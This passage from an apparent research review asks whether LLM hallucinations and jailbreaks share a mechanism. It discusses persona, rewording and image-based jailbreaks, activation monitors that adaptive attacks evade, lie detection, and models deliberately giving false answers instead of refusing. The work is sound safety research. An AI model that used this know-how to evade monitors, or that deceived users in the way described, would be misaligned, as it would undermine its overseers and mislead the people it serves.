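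Rewording fits neither description well. The refusal signal was active after the prompt, yet the model complied, so an active signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. This result also conflicts with the paper's summary, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues plotted only successful jailbreaks, so the patterns don't show how successful jailbreaks differ from failed attempts of the same class.

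The harm signal returns during the answer, so even a model that did not detect the harm in the prompt can detect it while writing. The measurement is somewhat generous, because for each class the researchers used the token where the signal peaked. But the finding agrees with *Any-Depth Alignment*, in which harmful answers became easier to distinguish as they got longer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one case of late recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the prompt hid a dangerous word in a word puzzle. The model wrote the word piece by piece without combining the pieces into an internal representation of it. Even after writing the word, it did not connect the topic with the request for instructions. Its "harmful request" features became strongly active only once it had begun to answer, and it refused at the start of the next sentence. Artificially activating a feature for the full request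 straight after the word appeared could make the model refuse at once. The link from recognition to refusal therefore worked, but the model initially failed to combine the topic and the request for instructions, both of which were familiar to it.

They also suggest how such gaps could arise. Pretraining seems to produce features for particular dangers, and post-training seems to connect these to a general "harmful request" feature that leads to refusal. Autoencoder-like dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. If this is right, a disguised request gets past the model whenever the request fails to activate one of the connected features in time.

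### Can developers repair the connection?

If the harm signal survives but doesn't lead to refusal, strengthening the connection should help. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful prompts activate both signals. With p_harm and p_ref as the strength of each, the loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. For m = 0.5, a persona attack with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, a similar loss pushes both signals down, and the researchers apply the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

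Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.7 on both main models, and the trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. These results are good evidence that the two signals matter, but they don't isolate the effect of the connection between them, because the loss also trains the harm signal and the full method includes ordinary examples of refusal.

Simply adding the harm signal while the model runs works much worse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a monitor that read the harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt and flagged no harmless ones. But when the researchers added the same harm direction during the answer, the best settings restored refusal on 71 to 83% of harmful prompts and also caused refusals on 40 to 50% of harmless ones. The monitor's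 perfect score was therefore not evidence that the model would refuse if the signal were stronger.

### Do jailbreaks look unusual from the inside?

Kadali and Papalexakis found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts formed separate groups in the activations of eight models of several designs. Some of the models had no safety training, so the separation can't consist only of a recognised rule violation. It may partly reflect differences in the prompts' style. In a model stripped of its safety training, skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. The researchers trained their classifiers on jailbreaks, so the result is less informative about new kinds of attack.

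*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built without any jailbreak examples. At each layer, the detector measures how close a prompt lies to a stored set of harmless prompts. It learns the typical sequence of distances for harmless prompts and flags prompts whose sequences differ. Jailbreaks tended to begin near plainly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

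A measure of how unusual the activations are at the last layers could therefore miss them, since their path through the layers is unusual even where the final activations are not. Chua and colleagues found a strong harm signal late in the model for persona attacks, which seems to conflict with this. Both results can be right, because one measurement follows a single direction while the other compares whole sets of activations, and the studies used different models and attacks.

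Across ten kinds of attack on Llama 2 7B, the detector gave a jailbreak a higher risk score than a harmless prompt 94% of the time on average, with little variation between attacks. At a setting that caught 95% of jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. So it generalised to classes of attack it had not been trained on, at least among known attacks.

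Even these error rates would cause trouble in a public chatbot. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks but also flags 5% of harmless prompts, it would flag about 50 harmless prompts per thousand, and only about one flagged prompt in 54 would be a jailbreak.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues optimised prompts to fool both the model and its detector. One existing detector checks for a refusal direction in selected layers. Against it, 81% of attacks on Llama 2 succeeded and 78% both succeeded and went unnoticed, so the detector caught only about 4% of the successful attacks. The new detector still caught 85% of jailbreaks adapted to it, though on a different model, Vicuna 7B. The detectors that checked one direction or a few layers failed on inputs optimised to fool them, much as the image classifiers did.

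### A change of character

A rival explanation is that some jailbreak prompts change the kind of speaker the model imitates. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by many sorts of people, and post-training makes it usually write as one character, a helpful and cautious assistant. A jailbreak could then succeed because the model generalises well and correctly predicts what a different character would write.

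The same model invented a sport for Michael Batkin in plain text but declined to answer as the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the assistant's side of a conversation directly activated the "can't answer" features. Weakening the assistant character might therefore weaken abstention, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the character from that of the conversation format.

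Older behavioural evidence comes from studying lies. Scott Alexander's *The Road To Honest AI* describes work by Jan Brauner and colleagues, who asked models unrelated yes/no questions after the models had lied or told the truth, including a nonsense question about dancing blobfish. The answers to enough such questions revealed whether the model had lied, with detection scores usually between 0.7 and 1.0. Lying thus went together with different answers on unrelated topics, as would be expected if the model's character had changed. That explanation is Alexander's guess, and most of the work used models of the GPT-3 generation.

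The persona attacks in *HARC* are consistent with this view. A character who knows that a request is harmful and doesn't mind would produce an active harm signal and a suppressed refusal signal. Competing objectives would produce the same pattern, because an instruction to stay in a role can outweigh refusal without changing the speaker more broadly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether the persona also changes answers to harmless questions on topics the prompt doesn't mention.

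*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to testing how roleplay jailbreaks work. It compares fixed pieces of roleplay text in different contexts and measures their effects on the model's behaviour and internal signals. Changing activations at particular places in the model had local effects, but these did not establish that roleplay works through either harm recognition or refusal. The pieces of text also mixed several ingredients, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the persona.

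## Studies that test both failures together

If hallucinations and jailbreaks share a cause, a remedy for one should also reduce the other. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two small open models that answer questions about images. Remedies for each failure also reduced the other, and the researchers offer a mathematical explanation.

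### The mathematical argument

They treat a jailbreak as a search over tokens. The attacker picks a harmful answer y\* and changes the prompt to lower

L_jail = −log p(y\* | changed prompt)

They treat hallucination as misplaced attention. For each token it writes, a model gives every position in its input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If A_ij is the weight that output token i gives to position j, and t is a chosen target position, the loss is

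L_hall = Σᵢ (−log A_it + λ Σ_{j≠t} log A_ij)

Lowering this loss moves attention towards t and away from everything else, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The formula has no term for truth, but lowering the loss could make the model more accurate if t happens to be the position that holds the right answer.

The paper's first proposition is that the two losses approach the same value as the model becomes certain, meaning that all attention goes to t, the scores (logits) of all other tokens become negligible relative to the target's, and λ goes to zero even faster. The proof sets the difference between the losses to zero and solves for the relationship that makes it zero, so it assumes the equality it is meant to prove. The equality can fail. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the target token a score of 10 and every other token 0, and puts all its attention on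 t. With λ = 0, the attention loss is 0, but the jailbreak loss is log(1 + 31,999/e¹⁰) ≈ 0.9 per token.

The second proposition is about the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which a small change to the input alters each loss fastest. Both gradients contain a factor that describes how the change shifts attention, and Jin and colleagues argue that they point in similar directions when λ is large. The first proposition requires λ to approach zero, so the two propositions don't describe the same situation. The shared factor is also weak evidence of a link, because it appears in the gradient of any loss that depends on the attention layer's output, including the loss for a correct and harmless answer.

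To test the propositions, they optimised both losses for 80 steps on 50 commonsense questions, with image input switched off. Both losses fell, as expected, since the algorithm was minimising them. The gradients of the two losses had a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. The similarity was already this high at λ = 0.1, where the second proposition makes no prediction. They did not compare these gradients with the gradient for a harmless answer, which might be just as similar.

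### Trying each remedy on the other failure

The tests of remedies are more informative. Jin and colleagues took two methods designed to reduce hallucination, OPERA and VCD, which change how the model generates text, and two defences against jailbreaks, which add instructions to the prompt. The table gives results for one set of 500 questions about misleading images and one attack that puts the harmful request into an image:

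| Remedy | Designed against | Correct answers, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct answers, MiniGPT-4 | Successful attacks, LLaVA-1.5 | Successful attacks, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
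| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

A second set of questions and a second attack gave similar results. These effects are large, and every remedy helped with both failures.

These improvements could still come from greater caution. If a remedy made a model refuse 60% of all prompts regardless of content, an attack success rate of 80% would fall to 32% without any change in how the model handles harm. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the treated models refused harmless requests, so we can't rule this out for jailbreaks. But blanket refusal can't explain the rise in correct answers, because it would have cut them from 20% to 8%.

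The wording of the defences may also explain that rise. Goal Prioritization has the model write down its thoughts before it answers, and AdaShield-Static tells it to examine the image carefully. Either instruction could help with misleading images, regardless of what causes jailbreaks. Conversely, because both attacks relied on images, a method that changes how a model uses an image might disrupt them without improving its recognition of harm.

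The ranking of the remedies also fits poorly with a single mechanism. In every test, the models gave more correct answers with OPERA than with VCD but resisted fewer attacks, and the same was true of Goal Prioritization compared with AdaShield-Static. A remedy that acted more strongly on a shared cause should have improved both results more, unless it had side effects. The two models are hardly independent, since both combine an image reader with a version of the same seven-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna.

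### Studies of text models disagree

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, followed up this work in a text model, Llama 3 8B, and found the opposite relationship. They trained a small add-on to give false answers, used it to find a direction for hallucination in the model's activations, and steered the model in the opposite direction. At a steering strength of 3, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. At a strength of 5, accuracy was 26.1% and the rate of unsafe answers was 74.8%. Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusal. Steering this strongly may damage refusal for reasons unrelated to hallucination, so the result should be compared with steering along random directions of the same size.

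Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that carry both kinds of information. They fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while removing from each update the part that would change its refusal features. Unsafe answers stayed at 0.6%, compared with 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model did slightly better on TruthfulQA. So even if the two behaviours share components, training can apparently change one without the other. However, the protected version also used 200 harmful prompts in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the updates.

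Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, also found that the two failures rise and fall together. In six models, they identified a small set of neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. When they multiplied this activity by up to 3, the models generally accepted more false premises, gave in more often to users who challenged a correct answer, and complied with more harmful requests. Reducing the activity had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated part of this work and confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and affect accuracy. However, the neurons seem to be a sample from a larger group with similar activity, so the paper did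 not confirm that these particular ones are special.

Over-compliance would be a different kind of shared cause from misplaced attention or distance from the training data, and it may explain why the studies disagree. An intervention that makes a model less likely to answer should reduce both invented facts and harmful answers. One that makes it more likely to state facts it has learned could improve its score on tests of common misconceptions while weakening refusal. The correlation between the two failures would then depend on which intervention the researchers choose.

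### Jailbroken answers that are themselves false

The way researchers count jailbreaks makes any such correlation harder to interpret. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that many answers counted as successful jailbreaks would not help anyone carry out the request. Some changed the subject or argued against the request, and others gave wrong or incoherent instructions. Mei and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, but only the wrong instructions are plausible falsehoods.

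Human experts reviewed 200 of the answers and judged 90 to be harmful. The automatic judges did much worse than their totals suggest:

| Judge | Answers counted as jailbreaks | Of these, harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| Mei and colleagues' method | 79 | 68 | 22 |

The search for refusal phrases gave nearly the right number of harmful answers, but more than half of the answers it counted as harmful were harmless, and it missed more than half of the harmful ones.

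Such errors are still common. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time according to a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checked the steps in harmful answers against web sources and, on three of four benchmarks, reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid.

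A false answer to a harmful request can also be deliberate rather than a hallucination. Wu and colleagues also collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave wrong information instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods each classified between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, and Wu and colleagues' own method classified 42% that way.

A jailbreak with a false answer is still a jailbreak, but it gives the attacker less help, so researchers need to separate two rates:

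P(useful harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is right, given that it complies)

Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests and half of those answers are right. The measured jailbreak rate is 60% if the judge counts any compliance, but 30% if it counts only useful answers. If a remedy for hallucination raises the share of right answers to 90%, the rate based on useful answers rises to 54%, although the model refuses as often as before. The remedy then seems to make jailbreaks worse. The opposite bias appears if researchers count a false harmful answer as both a jailbreak and a hallucination, because any increase in compliance then raises both counts.

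The newest models add less of this noise. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Mei and colleagues' finding may therefore apply much less to today's leading models, though judges that accept any answer without a refusal phrase can still miscount.

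### An experiment that could decide the matter

To find out whether the failures share a mechanism, researchers need to control what a model learned and score the failures separately. They could do this safely with invented facts and a harmless forbidden topic. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) have already used harmless forbidden topics in *The Jailbreak Tax*, where they trained models to refuse mathematics or biology questions so that they could check jailbroken answers against known solutions. Some attacks made the model answer but cut its accuracy by up to 92%, and an attack's success rate did not predict this loss.

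Researchers would train models with an open design on a public corpus, plus added text about thousands of invented people. Each person's birthday would appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, chosen at random. The added text would also include the rules of an invented card game, so that every model could explain them. Post-training would then teach the models to refuse questions about the game. The refusal examples would cover either 4 or 16 of 20 kinds of wording, such as plain questions, other languages and fictional settings, but the total number of examples would be the same in both cases. Every model's training would leave out the same four kinds.

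On questions about people, a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one −1, while abstaining would earn −1 for some models and 0 for others. This repeats Kang and colleagues' reward manipulation. Separately, some models would earn a bonus for following instructions about how to word an answer. Neither reward would apply to questions about the game, and "I don't know" would use different words from a refusal. Otherwise, the researchers would be training the link they wanted to test.

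Testing two settings each for coverage, abstention and compliance takes eight post-trained models per pretraining run. One run is not enough, because which prompts get past refusal depends partly on the pretraining seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models prompt by prompt. The rates at which prompts got past refusal correlated at 0.98 between two post-trained copies of the same pretraining run, but at only 0.81 between runs with different random seeds. Five pretraining runs would give 40 models, and researchers could compare the eight combinations of settings within each run.

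Before any test, the researchers would publish how often each birthday appeared and how far each test request was from the nearest refusal. A separate model should measure that distance, so that the tested model's errors can't distort it. The researchers would also give the same requests to copies of the model without refusal training, to check that the unusual wordings were not simply harder to understand.

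**Scoring.** *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Researchers could use these categories to count every attempt to explain the game as a jailbreak, whether or not the explanation is correct, and measure hallucination only on the questions about people. They would also ask harmless questions about real card games to measure caution. These questions should vary in how closely they resemble the forbidden ones, because *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models are more likely to refuse harmless questions that are closer to cues they learned to refuse.

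The explanations set out earlier, with over-compliance as the candidate for a common mechanism, then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Wrong birthdays | Forbidden answers about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Fall as a birthday appears more often | Rise with distance from the refusals; fall with wider coverage |
| Rewarded guessing | Fall when abstaining earns more | No change |
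| Competing objectives | No change | Rise with the bonus, even on wordings that the refusals cover |
| Failure to use known facts | Persist for dates that the model gives correctly under another wording | No clear prediction |
| Character shift | Rise under the same role-play wordings that produce forbidden answers | Rise most under role-play wordings |
| Over-compliance | Fall when abstaining earns more; rise with the bonus | Fall when abstaining earns more; rise with the bonus |

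Two results together would refute over-compliance as a common mechanism in these models. The first is that a higher reward for abstaining halves the number of wrong birthdays in all five pretraining runs but changes the rate of forbidden answers by less than two percentage points. The second is that the bonus increases forbidden answers but doesn't change the number of wrong birthdays. With 2,000 test requests per model and a failure rate of 30%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so averages over the runs could detect a two-point difference.

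If both rewards changed both rates, the models might only have become more cautious, so researchers would need to check whether they also refused more harmless questions. To test Jin and colleagues' version, researchers could apply an attention remedy to the trained models, then compare treated and untreated models that refuse harmless questions equally often. If the remedy still reduced wrong birthdays but no longer reduced forbidden answers, misplaced attention would not be the shared cause. Consistency training would be a useful extra condition because it changes how a model responds to wording without teaching it new facts.

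An experiment on a small model might not show how larger models respond to jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a small model may resist some jailbreaks only because it can't read them. The experiment also couldn't measure how much each cause contributes to failures in released chatbots.

A card game also lacks the associations with danger that a model learns from ordinary text, and refusals of harmful requests may depend on those associations. Nikolić and colleagues found a partial way around this by rewording school mathematics problems to mention dangerous things. Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them. Researchers could use such problems to repeat the jailbreak half of the experiment on a released model, but the hallucination half requires control over its pretraining data.
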